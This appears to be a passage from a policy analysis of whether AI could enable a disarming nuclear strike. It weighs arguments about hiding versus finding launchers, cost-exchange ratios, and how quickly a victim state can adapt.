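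A country can protect its force without advanced AI by sending more submarines to sea or dispersing launchers. Pimpale accepts that preserving a means of retaliation tends to be easier than building a defence against it, but expects the attacker to answer each countermeasure faster than the victim can devise the next one. That is plausible when the attacker needs software to recognise a new decoy, but less so when it needs thousands more satellites or drones. The reversal in costs that Pimpale describes therefore looks possible for particular tasks, such as tracking launchers, but the evidence for a tenfold saving across a whole disarming strike is weak.

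### Hiding and finding

Pimpale mostly considers how AI could help the side that is searching. Edward Geist thinks AI may do more for the side that is hiding. *Military Deception* (2019), an article he co-wrote for War on the Rocks, calls the belief that information technology must favour "finders" more wishful thinking than technical assessment. It argues that AI could be at least as valuable to hiders as to finders.

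Geist also contributed to a broader RAND study by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. It treats hiding versus finding as one of four basic military contests. The others are quantity versus quality, centralised versus decentralised command, and cyber offence versus defence. The study recommends that American forces use AI for deception and to field more weapons. This gives some support to Geist's view, but the study concerns warfare in general and describes its assessment as preliminary.

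Even if AI helps finders more than hiders on average, it could still help an attacker too little for a disarming strike, since an attacker that finds 90 percent of 132 launchers misses about 13.

### Who adapts faster?

A good cost-exchange ratio does not help a victim that responds too late. A window of vulnerability is a period in which the attacker has a new capability and the victim has not yet adapted to it. The window opens if:

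time to notice + time to respond > time the attacker needs

For an attacker that needs three years, the deadlines are as follows.

| Victim's response | Time needed | When the victim must start |
|---|---|---|
| Send more existing submarines to sea | weeks, if boats and crews are ready | in the last weeks of the project |
| Cover roads with mesh | months | in the last year |
| Build a new submarine | five to seven years | two to four years before the project begins |
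| Change a warhead, at the usual American pace | about ten years | seven years before the project begins |

The quick responses may work only temporarily, since extra patrols wear out boats and crews, but they could keep a force safe while the victim develops a more lasting defense. The victim could also try to slow the attacker down. Pimpale mentions disrupting the attacker's supply chains, corrupting its training data and sabotaging its AI, but thinks these would work only before the attacker had trained sufficiently capable systems.

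If an attacker hides its progress, the victim has less time to respond. The victim would almost certainly notice 100,000 new satellites, though it might mistake their purpose, but it could easily miss software that had learned to pick out submarines in old sonar recordings. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* examines why states reveal some new military capabilities and conceal others, and describes China and Russia as disclosing theirs selectively to make rivals revise their plans. A state has good reason to hide its progress if it intends to strike, but has to show it if it hopes to make its rival give in without a war.

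The victim can keep secrets too, such as new patrol routes or better decoys. The attacker may then believe that it can still disarm the victim when it no longer can. But as with a secret reserve, a change the attacker has not noticed cannot deter it.

A state that cannot tell whether a window is opening can prepare for several possibilities at once. Pruet and colleagues list the ability to understand and adapt to a changing environment among the main ways AI will affect national power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to develop ways of countering rivals' fast-changing AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. For a nuclear force, this advice would favour measures that help against many kinds of attack, such as varied patrols and spare communication links. Other precautions are more dangerous.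 Pimpale warns that states that only suspect a rival is pulling ahead may rely more on launch on warning or threaten the rival's satellites, years before anyone could carry out a disarming strike.
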